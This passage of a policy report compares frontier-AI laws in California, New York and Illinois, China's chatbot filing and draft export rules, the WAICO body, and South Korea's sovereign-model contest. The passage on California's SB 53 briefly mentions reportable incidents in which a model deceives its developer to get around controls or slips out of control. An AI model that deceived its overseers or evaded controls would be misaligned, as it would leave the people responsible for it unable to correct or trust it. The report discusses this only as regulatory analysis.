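California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first of the three state laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Operations used in later retraining count towards the total (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

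New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 only with amendments that brought it close to California's law. The state has since opened registration for large developers (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026).

| | EU systemic-risk tier | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
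| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue for the full duties | No minimum | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office under the code, with a public summary where necessary | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
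| Annual independent audit | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. In "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described this as a first for a US state. California's law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but without an annual audit, officials may not learn of a violation unless an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

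The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The laws probably have more effect through publicity and lawsuits, because a company that breaks a published promise gives investors, customers and the state's lawyers evidence against it. California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts any laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has little revenue. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is a systemic-risk model in the EU but not a frontier model in California, because it would have to be trained on nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

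The state laws deal with unreleased models more directly than EU law does in one respect. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI accidents so far, might therefore not be reportable in California.

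### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

The Trump administration wants one national policy and regards state AI laws as a burden on American companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a draft law that would override them. The White House sent its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

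An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the government's case in court is uncertain. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, since the developers sell their models everywhere, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Like the pig law, SB 53 treats companies from California and other states the same. A free speech challenge may be stronger, because SB 53 forces companies to publish statements about controversial risks.

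Illinois still passed its law seven months after the order, and New York went ahead with registration. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace the three state laws, which remained on schedule.

A federal law could still change this quickly. If Congress copied the duties that California and New York share, companies would have one regulator instead of several but would otherwise notice little difference. Illinois's audits would be at greater risk because they go beyond what the other two states require. States would also lose the ability to try stricter rules, which is how the audits came about.

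### Whether the strictest rule becomes the common standard

Companies sometimes apply one jurisdiction's strict rules everywhere because running two systems costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the many EU rules that have spread this way. The effect depends on the market being too valuable to leave and on the product being hard to split into regional versions. A company that can easily make a separate version for Europe has little reason to give everybody the stricter one.

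Safety work on a frontier model is hard to divide by jurisdiction. A developer needs to test only once whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and the result is as valid in Illinois as in France. Securing the model's weights against theft likewise serves every jurisdiction. EU officials can also read a framework published for California and compare it with what the company has told them privately.

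The rules have converged somewhat. New York amended its law to match California's, Illinois followed a similar design, and most of the leading American developers have signed the EU's code. A company covered by all of these laws will probably build one system for reporting incidents and set it to the shortest deadline, which may be New York's 72 hours or the code's two days, depending on the incident. It would end up following the strictest parts of each law, including an audit if Illinois keeps that requirement.

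This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the companies already followed the same practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. The laws make these practices harder to abandon, but did not cause all of them. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy, so even the documentation is not fully unified.

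Developers can vary access to a model by jurisdiction much more easily than they can vary safety testing. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its image-processing Llama models in the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. The 2025 licence for Llama 4 again excluded people and companies based there. Concerns raised by the Irish data-protection regulator delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, two months after a much wider launch elsewhere. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition rules.

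These delays came mainly from privacy and competition law, and all of them began before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for models. Clear cases of a developer withholding a frontier model because of the systemic-risk tier are harder to find. European officials had to wait for Mythos in the spring because Anthropic had decided whom to trust with it, which had little to do with the Act.

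The common standard is therefore likely to cover what companies do before release, such as testing, security and documentation, and much less likely to cover who gets access to the finished model. It also leaves out developers that do not need European or American customers. Chinese companies that sell mainly at home are subject to their own government's filing rules, and people can download their open-weight models whether or not the developer has reported anything to regulators in the EU or California.

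## China's filing rules, technology export list and proposed world organisation

EU and Californian regulators have little power over Chinese AI companies that sell mainly at home, but these companies need approval from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Since 16 October 2026, companies have also had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring certain AI technologies abroad. In the same year, China founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai, which has 38 founding members but no known power over any company.

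### How a chatbot gets approved

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any public chatbot could.

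The provider first tests its own service, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office runs its own tests and forwards the case to Beijing, which issues a filing number if it is satisfied. The company has to wait for the number before it launches, so the procedure works like a licence, although it is called a "filing". An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a shorter registration with the provincial office.

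A technical document of February 2024 set the pass marks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document covers three things:

- **Training data.** The developer samples each source and leaves it out if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. CoinGeek reported this limit from an early draft, when it was unclear how anyone would measure it. People then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
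- **Answers.** Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, drawn from a bank that covers 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 500 or more forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which includes harmless questions about China's history and political system.

Because of the second set, the model has to discuss political subjects in a way officials accept. A developer cannot pass by making it refuse every question about politics.

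The first group of risks concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified control of information as a central goal of China's AI rules, and the pass marks are consistent with this. The classified American test, by contrast, covers only hacking. The CAC's concerns have since widened. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control over AI and to the use of AI in biology.

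The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 611 on 1 November 2025, plus 306 apps that had used the shorter procedure. The total has grown since then.

The CAC can order a company that skips the procedure to suspend its service, and can have foreign services blocked. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Apple later chose Alibaba as a partner for the AI features of iPhones sold in China. Companies can in principle challenge an official decision in court, but the CAC publicly lists only the services it has approved. A rejected company that will need approval for its next model also has good reason to fix the problem quietly rather than sue.

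Under rules described by the University of Cologne, providers of AI that imitates a human companion also need a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. According to IAPP, some large platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the requirements. Financial regulators were also drafting rules that would require banks and insurers to file their use of outside models with the CAC.

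### Control over development is weaker

The filing rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. They exempt research, development and internal use, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without asking the CAC. A factory can likewise run a downloaded model for its engineers. China has no equivalent of the EU rule that developers must report a model during training once they know it will exceed a compute threshold.

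The pass marks still affect development indirectly, because a developer that wants to sell to the public has to choose its training data with the assessment in mind. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies regulated development more directly by issuing measures on the ethics of AI research. China's ethics review system relies primarily on institutions reviewing their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

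A general AI law could go further. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by the middle of the year, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

One reason for this restraint is that the government wants the industry to grow. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the generative AI rules offer the Chinese public little protection and serve partly to inform and coordinate the industry. This seems right about physical and economic harms, but it understates how much the CAC can demand on political content.

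### The draft export list

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok, the government added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue. The addition gave Beijing a say in the sale. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the version of July 2025, which added battery manufacturing.

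On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's technology export list. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The bans cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, among the banned technologies.

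Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, sets out the thresholds for restricted technologies. A large model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. its training took at least 10^26 operations;
2. it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
3. it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first number is the same as California's threshold, but California uses it to decide who must publish a safety framework. The third condition depends on competing models, so a model could drop off the list because ten better ones had appeared. The draft sets separate thresholds for agents. For example, it covers technology that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once with sufficient speed and consistency.

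Rong applies these thresholds to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, is the most exposed of the four.

How a company takes a restricted model abroad matters as much as the model itself. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

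| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
| The developer makes a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
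| Someone else installs an unpublished model on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

With API access, the developer earns foreign revenue without handing over the weights. By contrast, in June the US government required a licence for foreigners even to use Anthropic's models. The exemption for lightweight versions fits the Chinese test less well because some technology reaches the user's device, but small models are rarely worth protecting.

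The treatment of open-source releases is harder to explain as a security measure. Publishing a model's weights transfers them to everyone permanently, yet the ministry promises to approve such releases almost as soon as the developer reports them. Installing the same model privately at one foreign bank would require an ordinary licence. The ministry says its aim is to support open-source innovation. China also gains influence when foreign developers build on its models. American officials similarly had economic reasons to exempt open models from their own review. Under automatic licensing, the ministry still learns of releases in advance, which would make it easier to impose stricter conditions later.

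### What already applies

The list is still a proposal, despite headlines such as *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final list had appeared by early December 2026.

The registration duty, however, began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. A company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the draft list and, if it is, register on the ministry's online system before exporting it. The duty covers sales of technology to foreigners, licences to use it abroad and changes that put its owner under foreign control. It also applies to deals that were already under way.

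Registration has not stopped the leading laboratories from releasing models. On 22 October, six days after the registration requirement took effect, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) noted in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?".

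### How far the state directs the laboratories

The government's power over AI companies is clearest when one tries to leave China. Manus, which makes a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Rong recounts that several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and that the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Such security decisions are final under China's foreign investment law, so the companies could not challenge the prohibition in court. New rules on outbound investment followed on 1 July. In August Manus announced that it had ended the deal and was operating independently again.

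Officials also discuss policy directly with the companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 between the commerce ministry, the planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the talks also covered unreleased models. The October draft is much closer to the lighter option. The companies may have persuaded officials, or officials may never have wanted the stricter option.

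The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's earlier AI rules to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies, who argued over drafts inside and outside the government. The Communist Party's concern about online content prompted the rules, but these groups worked out much of what the rules required.

There is less evidence that the state decides what laboratories build. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical problems, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The government could press a leading laboratory to change suppliers, but the laboratory could still prioritise developing its model.

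The state has strong control over what these companies tell the Chinese public and who may own them, but the companies compete hard and do not act as parts of a single national project. When DeepSeek launched a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own models by 97% within weeks. Alibaba also bought roughly a third of Moonshot and still sells a rival model. The companies differ on openness too, with Baidu keeping ERNIE 5.0 closed while DeepSeek publishes its full weights.

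Some restraint appears to come from the companies. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026) that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The release came a week after the ministries proposed to control hacking technologies, so Moonshot may also have been trying to satisfy the regulator.

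### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had announced it would join before the signing ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance.

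The organisation's goals include wider access to AI technology and services, and safe and ethical AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. The published descriptions do not mention any power to inspect laboratories, license models or punish members.

Ten African countries, 12 Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela signed the agreement in July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The named members do not include the United States or any EU country.

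The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members, and promised to work towards getting it running. WAICO therefore exists formally but is not yet fully operating.

Supporters see the organisation as a forum for countries that have no frontier models and little influence over those that do. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said the organisation could become a leading international institution. Many countries are indeed left out of international AI governance. A UN advisory body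 found in 2024 that 118 belonged to none of seven major initiatives.

The US government most clearly represents the opposing view, that such bodies extend Chinese influence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before China proposed WAICO, aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan addressed existing organisations, where it accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for surveillance. The same concern applies more strongly to an organisation that China proposed and hosts.

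The export rules offer some support for the American view. The commerce ministry promised easier exports of technology among WAICO members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. A government that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers could have a practical reason to join, whatever it thinks of the forum. Poorer members would also get access to the technology, which most international AI declarations have not given them. How much influence China gains in return will depend on how members vote, who pays for the organisation and whether China withholds the easier licences from members that disagree with it.

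## National sovereign-model programmes: South Korea's state contest

A country without frontier models can seek access to someone else's, as some WAICO members may hope to do, or pay for its own. A sovereign-model programme is a state-backed effort to build AI models under national control. South Korea has run its programme as a contest since 2025. The state lends chips and data to competing teams, tests their models at intervals and drops the losers. By autumn 2026 the science ministry doubted that the contest alone could produce a model near the frontier, and planned a second project with almost nine times the budget.

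### What governments mean by a sovereign model

Governments use "sovereign" to mean at least five things. Control over weights lets a country run and change a model without the developer's permission. Control over training data lets it decide what the model learns from, such as national archives. Control over hosting keeps the computers, and the requests that hospitals and ministries send to them, under domestic law. Some governments mainly want a model that handles their language well. Others want a secure supply, so they can still get a good model in three years whatever foreign companies and governments decide.

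A country can have some of these without the others:

| Control over | Foreign closed model in a local data centre | Foreign open-weight model on local computers | Model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, for versions already downloaded | Yes |
| Training data | No | Only for further training | Yes |
| Hosting | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Whatever the developer offers | Users can adapt the model | Yes |
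| Future supply | No | No | Only with enough chips and skilled staff |

The middle option is cheap and achieves a lot, so the case for training a model domestically depends largely on future access to foreign models. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, doubt that foreign open-weight models will remain a dependable substitute. Licences are getting stricter, and a developer that publishes its weights today may stop. A ministry could keep running a version it had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind newer models every year.

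### Five teams and borrowed chips

South Korea announced the contest in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied, and on 4 August the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five. Three belonged to large companies: the internet company Naver, the mobile operator SK Telecom and the conglomerate LG. The others were NC AI, which comes from the games industry, and Upstage, a start-up. The ministry turned down Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies.

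The target was a language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. *5 consortia selected* (The Korea Times, 2025) put the initial support at 200 billion won. This included about 10 billion won of shared datasets, some from the national archives and the statistics office, and 20 billion won of broadcast video. The state also lent GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to Upstage, NC AI and LG. It rented these chips from two other contestants, SK Telecom and Naver.

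The ministry planned to cut one team per round until two remained at the end of 2026, and to support those two through 2027. Each remaining team would get more chips as the field narrowed, going from 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs to about 1,000 by the second half of 2026. Renting these for six months costs roughly 40 billion won per team, an official said in a briefing transcribed in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

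The ministry can coordinate Korean developers this way without giving them orders. A team that wants the chips has to train its model as the ministry prescribes, let other companies use it commercially, and do well on tests the ministry has chosen. A company that stays out can still train whatever it likes with its own money, but it gives up the subsidy and the official title of "K-AI company", which matters more to a start-up than to Naver. Losing may be worse than not entering, since Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, later admitted that elimination had created a stigma.

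### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks (standard tests) counted for 40 of the 100 points. Ten outside experts, who read the teams' technical reports and training logs, gave up to 35, and 49 professional users gave up to 25. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

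These scores are weaker evidence of how close the models are to the frontier than they seem, because ten of the benchmark points depended on how each model compared with a foreign model its own team had set as a target. LG and Upstage both got all ten. Ryu acknowledged at the time that the Korean models still trailed the best in the world.

NC AI was eliminated because of its scores. Naver's scores were good enough, but the ministry disqualified it because of its encoders, the components that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken them from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In a briefing reported in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to*, Ryu said that using outside encoders was common practice. The problem was that Naver had kept their weights frozen, using them exactly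 as Alibaba had trained them.

Digital Today reports that the call for proposals asked for a domestic model whose developer did everything from design to pre-training. At the evaluation, the ministry applied a more specific minimum standard. A team may use open-source designs, but it must reset the weights and train them itself. It must also avoid licences that would let an outsider interfere with the model, and credit what it borrows.

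Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. Kan and colleagues add that the government had not made clear beforehand what teams could take from open source, though Ryu says Naver never asked.

Korean academics disagreed about whether the rule made sense. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University told Digital Today that a sovereign model must not carry a risk of technological dependence, particularly if it will be used in national infrastructure. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the legal rights mattered more, and that a country able to modify and operate a model independently need not insist that every part was built from scratch.

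Both positions are reasonable, but they serve different goals. Alibaba could not withdraw encoders that Naver had already downloaded, so disqualifying Naver did little to protect Korea's access to a working model, but it did protect the aim of learning to train one. Ryu said teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and a country that wants to build the next model needs people who have done each step. However, the contest lost a strong team over a part that the team might have been able to replace. The ministry seems to have noticed this problem, because it promised to score teams in later rounds by how much of the training they had done themselves.

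### The second round and Motif

The ministry now had three teams instead of four and reopened the contest. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined to try again, and only two consortia applied. On 20 February the ministry picked the one led by Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees that had lost in the first selection.

Motif was eliminated again on 18 August, this time with the best benchmark results of the four. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and work as an agent. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

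The ministry at first withheld the names of the category winners to avoid embarrassing the others. After two days of criticism, it published the names but not the overall ranking, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models, finally* (2026).

| Part of the evaluation | Points | Average | Gap between best and worst | Highest score |
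|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 | Motif on the global index, SK Telecom on the Korean tests |
| Expert panel | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | LG |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 | SK Telecom among professionals, LG among the public |

The global index was worth 25 points, and the published figures fit the ministry dividing each index score by four. Motif's 16-point lead over LG therefore shrank to about 4. A team 4 points behind Motif on benchmarks but 2.4 ahead with the experts could overtake it with a lead of just over 1.6 points among users. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both the experts and the users. They find the result baffling because a gap of ten or more points on this index has nearly always meant a large difference in capability.

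Ryu's defence was that Motif was weaker in usability and practical application. Those are fair things to test in a programme meant to supply public services, and SK Telecom and Upstage could point to products with many users. The defence would be more convincing if the user testing had been blind. Kan and colleagues say none of it was, so some testers may have preferred the more familiar company. Some in the industry also suspected that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis, which the ministry consulted, found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

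Motif filed a formal objection on 27 August but did not ask to be reinstated. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company wanted the detailed scores, the experts' criteria and an explanation of the user tests. It also asked how the panel had used its answers to questions about foreign shareholders. There was some reason to ask about ownership, because publishing a model's weights does not keep the people who trained it in the country. But if foreign investment can lower a team's score, the rules should state that in advance.

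On 10 September, the agency that handles objections answered Motif's six-page statement with one word, "dismissed", according to Kim (2026) in *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement… The Government's Response*. A ministry official said staff would meet the company to explain. The contest had no independent panel to which Motif could appeal, and the ministry that designed the tests also ran the review.

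### What changed after Mythos

Anthropic's selective release of Mythos in April 2026 and the US export-control order in June gave other governments reason to worry about access. Many politicians have since spoken about dependence on American AI. South Korea also changed its budget.

On 1 September the cabinet approved a proposal for the science ministry to spend 9.42 trillion won on AI in 2027, 84% more than in 2026. *2027 예산안 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) lists 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data. These two items make up a new frontier-model project of roughly 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). By comparison, the entire contest has a budget of 530 billion won through 2027.

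Two days later the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver, the company disqualified in January, to build a separate sovereign model for cybersecurity with up to 256 Nvidia GPUs. The consortium beat a group led by SK Telecom (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026)).

Officials have explained the frontier project by pointing to Mythos's capabilities rather than the June order. Ryu told reporters in October that global competition had entered a completely different phase since the model's preview in April (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity threats and the prospect of a widening gap between countries with and without frontier AI. Kan and colleagues put more weight on access, pointing to the suspension of Fable 5 and the delays to OpenAI's models.

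The two worries call for different purchases. A government that fears another sudden shutdown needs an adequate model it can run on its own computers, and the contest had already produced one. A government that fears having nothing as capable as Mythos needs far more chips. The Korean plan is mostly for chips, which fits the officials' explanation.

The new project also drops competition. Ryu said the contestants had told the ministry that reaching the frontier would require pooling resources. The state would buy shares, possibly in a single company formed by the leading developers, and private investors would have to match its investment. The contest's two finalists could join the project or keep adapting their own models for particular industries. One company may therefore end up with most of the chips that the programme first spread among five teams.

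Critics asked why this took a year to discover. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese AI were already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, another lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, demanded records showing who had decided to spend so much. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that some of the minutes were not yet in order (서 (2026), in *2026 국감 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*).

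Parliament did have a say over the money. In September, Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported that the government planned to pay for the project through a new Future Response Fund. On 2 December the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget and created the fund, but cut its planned spending by 6.4 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The next day, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) still put the AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, so most of the frontier project's funding probably survived the cut.

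### Switzerland and India

Switzerland developed its Apertus model without a contest. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so anyone with enough chips could check or repeat the work. South Korea's contestants have published weights, but a foreign researcher cannot similarly retrace how their models were made.

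The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The model was well behind the frontier even at release. Its builders were more interested in transparency, legal compliance and languages that commercial developers tend to neglect, including Swiss German and Romansh.

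India mostly subsidises chips and lets developers decide how to use them. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. Under the mission, private data centres supply GPUs to a national pool, and start-ups, universities and researchers rent them at a reduced price. By late 2025 the pool had about 38,000 GPUs, at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The government also selected a dozen organisations to build Indian models. One of them, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 GPUs and presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

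The Indian government has less control over the result than the Korean one because it doesn't run a tournament that forces developers to meet a common standard. It also doesn't rely on a single test, so a team like Motif could go on renting chips after a bad review. But a pool shared by many users gives none of them enough chips to approach the frontier.

### How close the models have come

None of the three Korean teams still in the contest is near the original target. The best of them scored 37 on the global index, while 95% of the score of Motif, another Korean model, would be about 45. The leading American models are further ahead. Bae has since described the more modest aim of bringing the Korean models closer to the open-weight models used around the world (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The third evaluation is under way,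 and the two finalists are now expected in February 2027 rather than at the end of 2026.

Motif's result is more encouraging. In early September, Motif 3 was ahead of the best American open-weight models on the index. Kan and colleagues estimate that its computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. Many governments could afford that, but few have a team that could build such a model. The frontier project may face a harder problem because, as Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out, the frontier will have moved by next year. A model that takes 18 months to plan, fund and train has to aim for a level of capability that nobody has yet seen.

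Chips are the clearest remaining dependence. About 83% of the frontier project's planned spending would go on Nvidia GPUs. South Korean companies design AI chips too, and Upstage works with one of them, FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues judge them to be behind Nvidia in scale, software and availability. South Korea has some bargaining power because it makes memory that Nvidia needs. Even so, US restrictions on chip exports could stop the country from training its next model, though its existing models would still run.

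Imported know-how is harder to measure. In June NAVER Cloud (2026) described itself as a co-developer of open frontier models with Nvidia and said it would apply what it learned to HyperCLOVA X, the model it trains from scratch on its own data. The contest's rule about resetting weights would probably allow this, since it covers only where a model's weights come from.

### When local control matters more

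Bae opposes abandoning the contest, arguing that industry does not always need a frontier model. Cost, speed and security may matter more to a factory, and a smaller model adapted to its work may serve it better. A hospital that cannot send patient records abroad cannot use a stronger model hosted overseas to process them. On the evening of 12 June, any model running on a customer's own computers was more useful than Fable 5.

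Lee Seong-yeop doubts that users will see it this way. If the frontier project succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to prefer its model, which would leave the contest's winners with few customers. The government is trying to create demand in the meantime. Its 2027 budget proposal includes 250 billion won for a public chatbot and agents that use Korean models, with capacity for about 10 million users a day. Industry is also asking the government to buy more domestic AI for its own offices.

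Whether a weaker local model is good enough depends on the task. For summarising documents or answering questions about benefits, it only has to meet the user's needs, even if a foreign model is better. In cyber defence, its usefulness also depends on which models attackers have. If attackers can use a model that finds flaws the Korean one misses, keeping the Korean model's weights in Seoul will not help defenders find those flaws.

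## Open protocols for AI agents: the Model Context Protocol and its rivals

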